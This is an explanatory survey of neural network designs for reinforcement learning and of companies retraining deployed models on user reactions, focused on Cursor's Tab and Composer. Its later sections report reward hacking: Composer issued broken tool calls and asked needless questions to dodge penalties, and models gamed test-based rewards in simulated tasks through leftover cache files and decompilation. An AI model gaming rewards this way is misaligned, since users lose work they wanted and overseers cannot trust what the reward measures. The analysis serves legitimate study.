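The update rules of reinforcement learning work with many kinds of neural network. Policy gradients require a network that outputs action probabilities, and Q-learning requires one that predicts action values. But the choice of network affects what information about users a model can use and how much feedback it needs. In some large language models, it also affects whether an update changes the weights that produced the rated answer.

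### Five kinds of network

A feedforward network takes in a fixed-length list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, without loops. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.1, the total is 0.3, which the neuron outputs unchanged. With weights of −0.5 and 0.1, the total is −0.3 and the neuron outputs 0. Without this function, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer. The final layer outputs either values or action probabilities.

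The classic example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network took 198 numbers describing the board and estimated who would win. The program tried each legal move and chose the one with the best resulting estimate. It learned by temporal differences. A version with a single hidden layer of 80 neurons played 1.5 million games against itself and reached roughly the level of the best human players. The dice helped by forcing it into positions it wouldn't otherwise have explored.

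Convolutional networks are designed for images. They apply a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image to detect the same pattern anywhere, so a network that learns to recognise a ball in one corner can recognise it in another. Later layers combine simple patterns into larger ones. DQN, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2013, used this design to play Atari video games. Its input was the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. An ordinary neuron connected to all those pixels would need 28,224 weights, while each filter in DQN's first layer needed 256.

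DQN learned by Q-learning and output a value for each joystick action. This design suits a joystick, which has at most 18 actions. To stabilize training, DeepMind stored past moves, trained on random selections of them, and calculated the targets with an older copy of the network. In results from 2015, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers that it updates after each item:

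h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

Here h is the memory, x is the new item, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a simple function like the one above. In 2019, Google researchers described a YouTube recommender that used a recurrent network to read a user's history. The recommender gave a probability to each of millions of videos and learned by REINFORCE. The researchers added importance weights because other versions of the recommender had produced most of the logs. They tested the system on live users. A recurrent network must fit the whole history into a memory of fixed size, and training is slow because the steps must be computed in order.

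Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, avoid both problems by letting each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The network first converts every token into a list of numbers. In an attention layer, it calculates three further lists for each token: a query, a key and a value (which has nothing to do with the values in Q-learning). The share of attention that token i gives to token j is

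e^(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m e^(q_i·k_m/√d)

where q_i·k_j measures how well the query of i matches the key of j, and d is the length of these lists. If only two tokens are available and their match scores after the division are 2 and 0, they get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The layer adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. In a complaint about a printer, for example, the word "it" can draw most of its information from the word "printer". Feedforward layers then process each token separately, and after many rounds of both, an output layer gives a probability to each possible next token. Developers usually train transformers with PPO, GRPO or methods such as DPO and KTO that learn from stored ratings.

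Vision-language-action models extend transformers to robots. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes in pictures from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". A transformer with about four billion weights outputs the next step in words, such as picking up the cup. A further 860 million weights, called the action expert, produce 50 joint and gripper commands per second. The action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a plausible movement, a technique called flow matching. Researchers usually train such models to imitate human demonstrations first. Some then apply PPO, but Physical Intelligence uses a different method, described below.

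| Network | What goes in | What comes out | Usual learning method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | A fixed list of numbers | Values or action probabilities | Temporal differences, actor-critic methods | TD-Gammon |
| Convolutional | Images | A value for each action | Q-learning | DQN |
| Recurrent | A sequence, one item at a time | Probabilities of the next action | REINFORCE with importance weights | YouTube's 2019 recommender |
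| Transformer | Tokens | Probabilities of the next token | PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO | Chatbots and coding assistants |
| Vision-language-action | Images, joint positions and an instruction | Text and robot movements | Imitation, then PPO or training on labelled advantages | Physical Intelligence's robot model |

These pairings are conventional, but a recurrent network can also learn by Q-learning, and a convolutional one by policy gradients. The number of possible actions probably matters most in choosing between the two methods, since Q-learning has to find the highest-valued action among them.

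### Value heads, critics and reward models

A language model doesn't predict rewards, so developers who want such predictions have to add to it. The smallest addition is a second output layer called a value head. The model's usual output layer turns an internal list of several thousand numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, while the value head turns the same list into one number, the expected reward. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the head needs only 4,097 weights. However, the two outputs share the rest of the network, so learning to predict rewards also changes how the model writes, unless the developers block those changes.

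A separate critic avoids this interference, but *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it adds a heavy burden of memory and computing, which GRPO avoids by dropping the critic. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the same team at the Chinese company Alibaba left critics out of its analysis because it had found reliable ones difficult, if not impossible, to build by a general method. A live service has more reason to keep a critic, since it can rarely collect the groups of answers that GRPO compares.

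A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a critic predicts the rewards still to come. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta from Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They replaced its output layer with a classification head, which gives the probability that a user will react to the answer with a heart emoji. The model reads up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request and the answer. If it predicts a probability p, its error is −log p when the user gave a heart and −log(1 − p) otherwise. A prediction of 10% gives an error of 2.3 if the user gave a heart and 0.1 if they didn't.

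About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their million training examples so that the model would have enough of them to learn from. A predicted probability of 10% therefore corresponds to a real one of roughly 0.1%. The scores can still rank answers, but they overstate the chance that a user will give one a heart.

For helpfulness, the team used a larger model with 70 billion weights, again with a classification head, and trained it on pairs of answers that hired experts had compared. The probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's score and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of winning. Reward models made this way start with what the language model has already learned about text, so a million reactions can be enough to train them. They may also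 inherit gaps in what it learned, and the classification head cannot check whether an answer is true.

### When serving and training use different experts

A system that trains a live language model usually runs the model in two separate programs. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, one program answers users, another calculates weight updates, and a third judges users' reactions. The first program receives new weights at set points, so users don't have to wait for training to finish.

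The serving and training programs do the same calculations with different shortcuts. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can produce slightly different totals. These differences usually change the probabilities only a little in a dense transformer, where every weight helps to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, they can change which weights the model uses.

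A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its feedforward layers with collections of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. This gives the model more capacity without a matching rise in the computation for each token. Most of the experiments below use Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights but applies only about three billion to each token.

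*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, gives the example of a token for which the serving program selects experts 2 and 7. Suppose expert 7's score is 1.001 and expert 4's is 1.000. A tiny rounding difference in the training program can put expert 4 ahead. The update then changes expert 4, which had no part in the answer the user rated, instead of expert 7.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the serving and training programs choose different experts for the same token. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in a serving program, then ran the same text through a training program. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities was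 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model with eight billion weights.

Updating the weights makes the problem worse. After each update, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer had changed. This makes the importance weights of individual tokens swing wildly. Their remedy, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), uses one importance weight for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the tokens' weights:

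s = [π_new(y | c) / π_old(y | c)]^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. If a routing change multiplies half of the tokens' probabilities by 1.25 and the other half by 0.8, the geometric mean is exactly 1. GSPO then either keeps or clips the answer as a whole. In the team's experiments, it trained stably where GRPO needed extra help, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models.

Ma and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, rollout routing replay. The serving program records which experts it used for each token, and the training program uses the same ones. This halved the KL divergence between the programs, to 0.00075. They then trained the model on mathematics for up to 180 rounds. Each round used 2,048 answers, either for one update or for eight smaller ones. The table gives the best average score on four tests and the round at which training collapsed.

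| Method | Updates per round | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 62.2 | Round 60 |
| GRPO with capped importance weights | 1 | 66.2 | Round 105 |
| GRPO with replay | 1 | 71.8 | None |
| GRPO | 8 | 48.8 | Round 120 |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.8 | None |
| GRPO with replay | 8 | 68.1 | None |
| GSPO with replay | 8 | 69.0 | None |

Replay also prevented a collapse on programming tasks, raising the score from 31.8% to 38.6%, and increased computing time per token by about 3.5%. The evidence for the collapses is convincing because they occurred on several tasks and on a second model. The gaps of one or two points between the stable methods are less convincing because each score is the highest from a single training run.

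Later experiments gave conflicting results about when replay helps. The December 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When the model made only one update from each batch of answers, replay brought no improvement, and importance weights that corrected for the difference between the two programs were enough. Without those weights, training collapsed even with replay. When the model made several updates from the same batch, it needed both replay and clipping. The researchers suggest that their results differed from those of Ma's team because they trained for longer and their serving program rounded more coarsely. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in probabilities by about 38%, but rewards rose just as they did without it.

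The explanation for GSPO's success is also in doubt. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that removed GSPO's importance weights but kept its rule for clipping whole answers. The learning curves were almost the same, which suggests that GSPO's success comes mostly from the clipping.

Replay forces the model to train along old routes, and *PR2* (2026) warns that experts the updated router would have chosen may then learn nothing. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed, but the model learned poorly when the weights could fall too close to zero.

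Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, discard the 8% of answers whose use of experts differs most between serving and training, and leave the routes unchanged. They tested this filter with capped importance weights in a system where answers came from older versions of the model. The best scores on two sets of competition problems averaged 4.5 points higher than with replay and 5.5 points higher than with capped weights alone. With fresh answers, the results were mixed. On one of the two sets, capped weights alone scored 80.0, capped weights with the filter 78.5, plain GRPO 77.7 and replay 74.9. The filter compares only how often an answer uses each expert, so it can't detect when two tokens swap experts.

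All these experiments used tasks that a program could grade. A service that learns from its users has the same mismatch, and it is probably worse because ratings may arrive days after the answer. To use replay, the service would also have to store the routes. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses eight experts per layer for each token, so the service would have to record 384 choices per token. At one byte per choice, a 1,000-token answer would need 384 kilobytes for its routes and about four for its text.

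### Adapters compared with full training

Training every weight of a large model takes far more memory than running it, and it leaves the company with a complete new copy to store. A LoRA adapter instead adds the product of two thin tables to each fixed table of weights W:

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter has 8,192. At rank 8 it has 65,536. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

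The best-known comparison is *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, using a policy gradient and a reward for correct answers. They tried many step sizes for each adapter and for full training, because an unsuitable step size could have made either look bad. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise in the results. A larger experiment with a Qwen model and harder problems gave similar results. The best step sizes for the adapters were about ten times those for full training, and the adapters needed about two thirds as much computation per pass.

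Thinking Machines Lab explains the result by counting information. If an answer is either right or wrong, its reward carries at most one bit. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had three million weights, which was more than enough to store them.

User ratings carry even less information. If 95% of ratings are thumbs-up, each one supplies at most 0.29 bits on average, so a million ratings supply fewer than 300,000 bits. This suggests that an adapter is large enough to store what a company can learn from its rating buttons. The argument doesn't cover methods that learn from the words in written replies, which contain much more information.

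Other studies mostly agree that adapters perform about as well as full training in reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews work in which adapters matched or slightly beat full training with PPO on human preferences, which are closer to user feedback than mathematics is. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter with 1.3% of the trainable weights reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on a set of competition problems, less than two points below full training's score of 73.3%. SRPO combines reward with token-by-token instruction, so it isn't a pure test of reinforcement learning.

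Adapters do worse than full training when the training data contain a lot to learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises experiments in which the model learned from correct examples instead of rewards. Across more than 100 tasks, adapters averaged about two points below full training, and the gap was larger on code and mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab also found that adapters did worse with large datasets, and that they learned more slowly when attached only to the attention layers. An adapter therefore seems a reasonable way to change a deployed model's behaviour, but a poor way to teach it a new field.

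Adapters are also convenient for a live service because one server can run many of them at once. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) uses a small Qwen model whose main weights never change. Each night, a program trains a rank-8 adapter on the day's accepted work, and the system loads it the next morning. If an update goes wrong, the operator can restore the previous adapter.

A small adapter doesn't protect users from a bad reward. Learning to praise the user more often takes very little information, so a rank-1 adapter probably has more than enough capacity for it.

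### A robot model trained on its own attempts

Physical Intelligence's robot model produces movements by flow matching, which makes it hard to calculate the probabilities that a policy gradient requires. Amin and colleagues therefore use a reinforcement learning method called RECAP, which gives the model a label during training that indicates whether each action was better than expected.

The robot attempts a task, and a person labels the attempt a success or a failure. Experts can take over during an attempt to correct mistakes. The reward is −1 for each time step, with a large extra penalty for failure. A separate critic with 670 million weights, much smaller than the policy, learns to predict the total reward still to come. If it predicts −40 at one moment and −30 five steps later, the advantage of the actions in between is −5 − 30 + 40 = 5, which means the robot made progress faster than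 expected.

If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, software adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". The model then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with these labels attached. When the robot is working, the software always adds the positive label to prompt the kind of action that went well in the past. The method can use old data from any source, and it labels every human correction as positive. After each round of new attempts, the company retrains both networks from the original checkpoint instead of the latest one, which helps prevent gradual drift.

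RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on the two hardest jobs, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. With the same robot data, RECAP also did better than a version of PPO that approximated the missing probabilities. The results come from the company that built the system. The training data included demonstrations and expert corrections, so the gains can't all be attributed to the robot's own attempts. The reward is unusually trustworthy because anyone can check whether a shirt has been folded. Physical Intelligence followed this model with *π0.7* (2026), and *Z-1* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models.

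### When deeper networks help

Reinforcement learning outside language models has traditionally used small networks with two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, tested whether deeper networks would work better. In their simulations, a robot had to reach a given goal without demonstrations or a designed reward. The critic learned to distinguish situations that had followed an action from those that came from unrelated attempts. The actor learned to choose actions that the critic linked to the goal. To make very deep networks trainable, the researchers added shortcuts that add each block's input to its output.

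Increasing the network's depth from four layers to as many as 64 multiplied scores by two to five on tasks with a robot arm, and by more than 50 on some tasks with a simulated human body. The largest gains were partly due to how badly the small networks did. The simulated person fell over or threw itself at the goal when the network had four layers, and walked when it had 16. Scores often jumped at a particular depth, and on one maze they kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

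Another experiment separated a deep network's ability to learn from its ability to gather useful experience. One network collected data, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because more layers didn't help if the data lacked the right experiences.

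This matters for live services, many of which learn from logs and can explore very little. In early tests on fixed datasets, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that depth helped. Standard temporal-difference methods also gained nothing beyond four layers. The study is therefore a good reason to try deeper networks in simulators, but it only weakly supports enlarging a recommender trained on logged clicks.

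### Why some deployed systems still use linear models

A linear model has no hidden layers. It predicts the reward by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The Yahoo news recommender that Li and colleagues tested in 2010 used a linear model, and so did a system that chose when to send toothbrushing reminders in a clinical trial.

Linear models suit problems with little data and simple choices. A news article may be old within hours, and a trial may have fewer than a hundred participants, so the system has to learn from a small number of reactions. With 20 inputs, a linear model has about 20 weights to estimate for each action. Standard formulas give the uncertainty of each prediction, which the system can use to decide where to explore. Staff can inspect the weights and notice, for instance, that the system has begun to favour late-night reminders. An update takes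 a fraction of a second, and linear models avoid the gradual loss of learning ability that can affect deep networks after many updates.

One drawback of a linear model is that it can't learn which combinations of inputs matter. If reminders help only people who skipped brushing their teeth that morning and are now at home, a designer has to add that combination as an input. A linear model also can't process a conversation or write an answer. Some developers compromise by using a large fixed network to turn text or images into a short list of numbers, and training only a linear model on those numbers.

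## Builders' reports: systems retrained on their users' reactions

Before language models had many paying users, developers hired people to react to the models' answers. In 2022, Anthropic reported that it retrained an experimental assistant about once a week. It paid people to talk to the latest version and choose the better of two answers, then used their choices to update both the reward model and the assistant. The code-editor company Cursor later collected reactions from programmers doing their own work and shortened the cycle to a few hours. It has published accounts of two systems trained this way: Tab, which suggests small edits as a programmer types, and Composer, which carries out whole requests.

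### Cursor Tab: learning when to make a suggestion

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. The editor displays any suggestion the model makes, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting. Sometimes no good suggestion is possible, because the code doesn't show what the programmer will do next.

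One solution is a separate filter. Jain cites an analysis of a rival product, GitHub Copilot, which found that Copilot used a small linear model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. It showed nothing if the model's score was below 15%. Cursor wanted to use what Tab's network had learned about code, so it trained the network itself to withhold suggestions.

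Jain illustrates the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, which is better than showing nothing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. To get the highest reward, the model should make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%, although it never has to state that chance as a number. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50%. The threshold reflects the company's judgement of how many bad suggestions a good one is worth. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

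Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect new data, and it receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time if they arrive evenly through the day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and programmers would again accept about 30, but the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

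That is a worthwhile improvement, but it may have more to do with timing than with better code. Jain doesn't explain how Cursor compared the two models or whether they differed in other ways. The training rewarded acceptance itself, so a plausible suggestion counted as a success even if the programmer found a bug in it an hour later.

### Composer: five hours from an edit to a new checkpoint

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code until it has finished a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor retrains the agent on users' reactions.

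Suppose a programmer asks Composer to correct the dates on a company's invoices. Composer edits two files. The programmer keeps one edit, undoes the other and writes, "Now the totals are wrong." The cycle then works roughly as follows:

1. Software in the editor turns what the programmer did into signals that Cursor can use for training.
2. Cursor's servers combine these signals with those from other sessions, billions of tokens in all, and convert them into rewards.
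3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. This is full training, with no adapter.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for serious losses of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which the company chooses the model for the user.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and progress requires large batches. They expect older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

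Composer is too large to copy around the world quickly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks said Composer 2's weights take up about one terabyte. Many weights don't change in a single training step, so the companies send only the differences, which can be about 20 times smaller than the full set. The servers then pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. Fireworks and Cursor built this system for training in simulated environments, and Cursor also uses it for live training.

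Live training is still inefficient, according to Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2. Cursor has to wait for users to try each new version, which leaves expensive chips idle. It also can't compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, as it can in a simulator. A bad live attempt also disrupts a user's work.

A model also has to be good enough for people to use before it can get feedback from them, so Cursor teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulated environments before training it on users' reactions. Dzhulgakov compares the live stage to the cherry on top of a cake. Cursor's experience suggests that live feedback can refine a model that is already good, but it doesn't show that live feedback can produce a good model in the first place.

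### Why Cursor trains on real users

To avoid these drawbacks, developers could train the model in simulation instead. Programming is unusually easy to simulate, since a company can copy a project onto a virtual computer and run tests on the result, but Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is much harder to simulate. A real programmer might leave out an important requirement, change the plan halfway through or reject working code because it doesn't fit the rest of the project. Developers can train another model to play the user, but the coding model then also learns from that model's mistakes.

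Cassano's second reason is that models sometimes detect that a training environment is fake and use tricks there that raise their reward, so they behave differently in training than with customers. Live training removes this difference because the environment is the product itself. Live data also reflect how particular groups work, and Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations.

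Training on real users ensures that the model practises on the right tasks, but the company can still score its work incorrectly. For example, when a programmer keeps a faulty edit, the model is wrongly rewarded for it.

Longer tasks may make scoring easier in one respect. In early 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work alone for hours to get less feedback, but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. Cassano expects the longer tasks to lengthen the update cycle again.

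### The A/B test

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with users of the Auto setting. It reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two effects are small if the percentages are relative changes. If users previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep 81.8%. If 10% of their follow-ups expressed dissatisfaction, the share would fall to 9.7%. Small gains could still add up for a company that releases several checkpoints a day, but one test can't show whether they do.

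Even if the new version caused these changes, the test can't show which feature was responsible. Composer became faster, and people who wait less may complain less even if the code is no better. Jackson and colleagues also don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. With Cursor's traffic, even a 2% change could easily be larger than chance would produce, but readers can't check this without those figures.

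The faults Cursor can detect depend on when it checks whether an edit is still there. An edit that crashes the program may disappear within minutes, but one that creates a security hole could remain for years. Neither measure of user reaction distinguishes good code from code whose faults nobody has found.

### Two ways that Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking during live training. In both, the model did less work on tasks that were likely to end in a bad score.

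The first concerned tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained invalid calls (calls with an error in them), so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose that a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt with valid calls gets −0.6 on average, while one with a broken call gets no penalty because it is missing from the training data. Training can't reinforce the broken call directly, but each penalty makes valid calls less probable on tasks of that kind. Since the probabilities add up to 1, broken calls become more probable. On easy tasks, valid calls get positive rewards and remain common. Cursor solved the problem by including broken calls as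 negative examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by not writing the code. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

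In an example with invented numbers, Composer receives 100 requests, and users keep 90% of its edits on the 70 simple ones but only 40% on the 30 risky ones. A kept edit gets a reward of 1, an undone edit gets −1, and asking a question gets 0. Editing on a risky request gets −0.2 on average, so asking a question gets a higher reward. If Composer stops editing on all the risky requests, the share of its edits that users keep rises from 75% to 90%, but users lose 12 edits they would have kept.

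Tab, too, earns a reward of 0 when it shows nothing. Cursor counted a 21% fall in Tab's suggestions as a success and a fall in Composer's edits as a failure. Both judgements are reasonable, because Tab interrupts people who haven't asked for anything, while Composer's users have requested a change. A reward of 0 for inaction doesn't reflect this difference in what people want from the two products.

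The example also shows a weakness in the A/B test. A model that replaces risky edits with questions could increase the share of edits that users keep. It might also reduce complaints and waiting time, because a question is quick to write and contains no faulty code. There is no evidence that this produced Cursor's results, but the three published measures don't rule it out. The share of requests that lead to an edit would be a useful fourth measure.

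### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit flaws in any part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation just produces a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively gives developers a bug report.

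Cursor's own examples give this argument little support. Cursor discovered the excess of clarifying questions through its monitoring, not through user complaints. This is unsurprising, since a single question looks reasonable to the user who gets it and the pattern appears only across many conversations. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance couldn't affect the reward.

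Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes training tasks made by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. Tests determine the reward. In one case, the model worked out the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor used AI monitoring agents to find both tricks.

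The argument is strongest for failures that users can see. If Composer reports that it has fixed a login page and the page still doesn't open, the programmer will probably object. The argument is much weaker for a missing security check or a calculation that goes wrong only in leap years. Users may be even less likely to notice failures outside programming, such as unjustified praise for a business plan.

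Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must make the model better. This is true by definition, but their two examples show how hard the condition is to meet. The argument also assumes that a model treats users alike. In simulations covered later, models learned to target the most susceptible users, so the others had nothing to report.

### The GPT-5 router

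A company can also learn from users without retraining the model that writes the answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a program called a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at greater length for each request. The *GPT-5 system card* reports that OpenAI continuously trained the router on real signals, including when users switched models, their preference rates for responses, and measured correctness.

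The task resembles a contextual bandit, with the request as the context and the choice of model as the action. If a user receives a poor answer and switches to the slower model, the router gets a useful correction. But a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch. The correctness signal could help in such cases, which makes this mixture more promising than approval alone. OpenAI didn't disclose how much weight each signal had or which learning algorithm it used.

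Speed makes users' approval especially hard to interpret here. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company shortened the default thinking time of a later model in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses. This changed a setting without changing the model's weights. But a router that learned from the same preference could send difficult questions to the fast model even when the slow model would have been right more often.

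Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance and that many people blamed GPT-5's router. Many had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model, saying it wanted to maximise choice. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED.

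Automatic switching lasted longer on the more expensive plans. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes it as a feature that users could turn off. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired it for the Plus and Pro plans, except for safety-related switches. After that, paying users generally chose how long the model should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists a setting for automatic extra thinking in ChatGPT Business.

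After more than a year in which it could have learned from a vast number of users, automatic switching still wasn't good enough, or popular enough, for OpenAI to keep it on its main consumer plans. This doesn't prove that live training failed. OpenAI had planned from the beginning to combine the models into one, and people may want to control a choice even when software makes it well.

### What the companies leave out

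The most important omission is the full reward. Jain gives a simplified version for Tab, while Jackson and colleagues reveal parts of Composer's only by describing how it went wrong. Cassano declined to answer a question about the reward signal for Composer 2. Secrecy makes commercial sense, since a competitor could copy the formula, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether training was meant to improve the same measures used in the A/B test. If so, the test shows that the training worked as designed, but gives less evidence about whether users benefited in other ways.

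Cursor also doesn't report how many checkpoints failed its tests, or how many it released and later withdrew. A method that made Composer worse in nine out of ten updates would be much less reliable than one that nearly always improved it, even if both produced the same best checkpoint. Cursor also doesn't compare live training with spending the same money on more simulated tasks, so the A/B test can't show that users' reactions were the best source of improvement.

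Omissions can also lead readers to credit training for abilities that came from elsewhere. Cursor's original announcement of Composer 2 didn't mention that the company had built it on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users found out, a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Another executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model.

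The reports are still useful despite these gaps. Cursor had little to gain from making up the reward hacks it reported, so its account of them is more credible than a sales claim. The reports also show that a company can retrain a large language model on users' live reactions every few hours and keep the product working. But companies choose what to publish, and one whose live training failed would have less reason to write about it.

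Later announcements leave it unclear whether Composer's five-hour cycle continued. In announcing Composer 2.5, Cursor described a new way to correct individual mistakes during training. Software inserts a hint where the model went wrong, and the model learns to give the same probabilities without the hint as with it. Cursor didn't mention retraining on live reactions. In July 2026, it introduced Grok 4.5, which it had trained with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor that captured real interactions between programmers and agents. Training on recorded sessions can teach a model how people work, but it differs from repeatedly releasing a model and rewarding it for the reactions it gets.

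SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). On November 30, the editor became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX has far more computing power, which could make frequent retraining cheaper. But to learn whether the edits that programmers keep are any good, the company would still have to follow the code for months and count the bugs and security holes that emerge.

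## Randomised tests on live users

Cursor reported the results of its Composer test as three percentages. Meta and a group of university researchers have published much fuller accounts of randomised tests that based rewards on heart reactions, clicks and toothbrushing. Separate experiments with recruited volunteers examined whether people give high ratings to advice that is bad for them, which those tests didn't measure.

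### From news clicks to viewing time

Li and colleagues measured the 12.5% gain in clicks for Yahoo's news recommender in 2010 by replaying logged data, not by running an A/B test. They replayed a log of clicks on randomly chosen articles, with more than 33 million events, to each algorithm. An event counted only if the algorithm chose the article that the visitor had actually seen. They discarded the other events, because nobody knows whether those visitors would have clicked on the article the algorithm chose. With 20 articles to choose from, about one event in 20 is kept.

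Their algorithm explored by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate and choosing the article with the highest total. It would choose a new article with an estimate of 3% and a bonus of 3% over an established one with an estimate of 4% and a bonus of 1%. As more readers saw the new article, its bonus would shrink, and the algorithm would keep choosing it only if people clicked on it.

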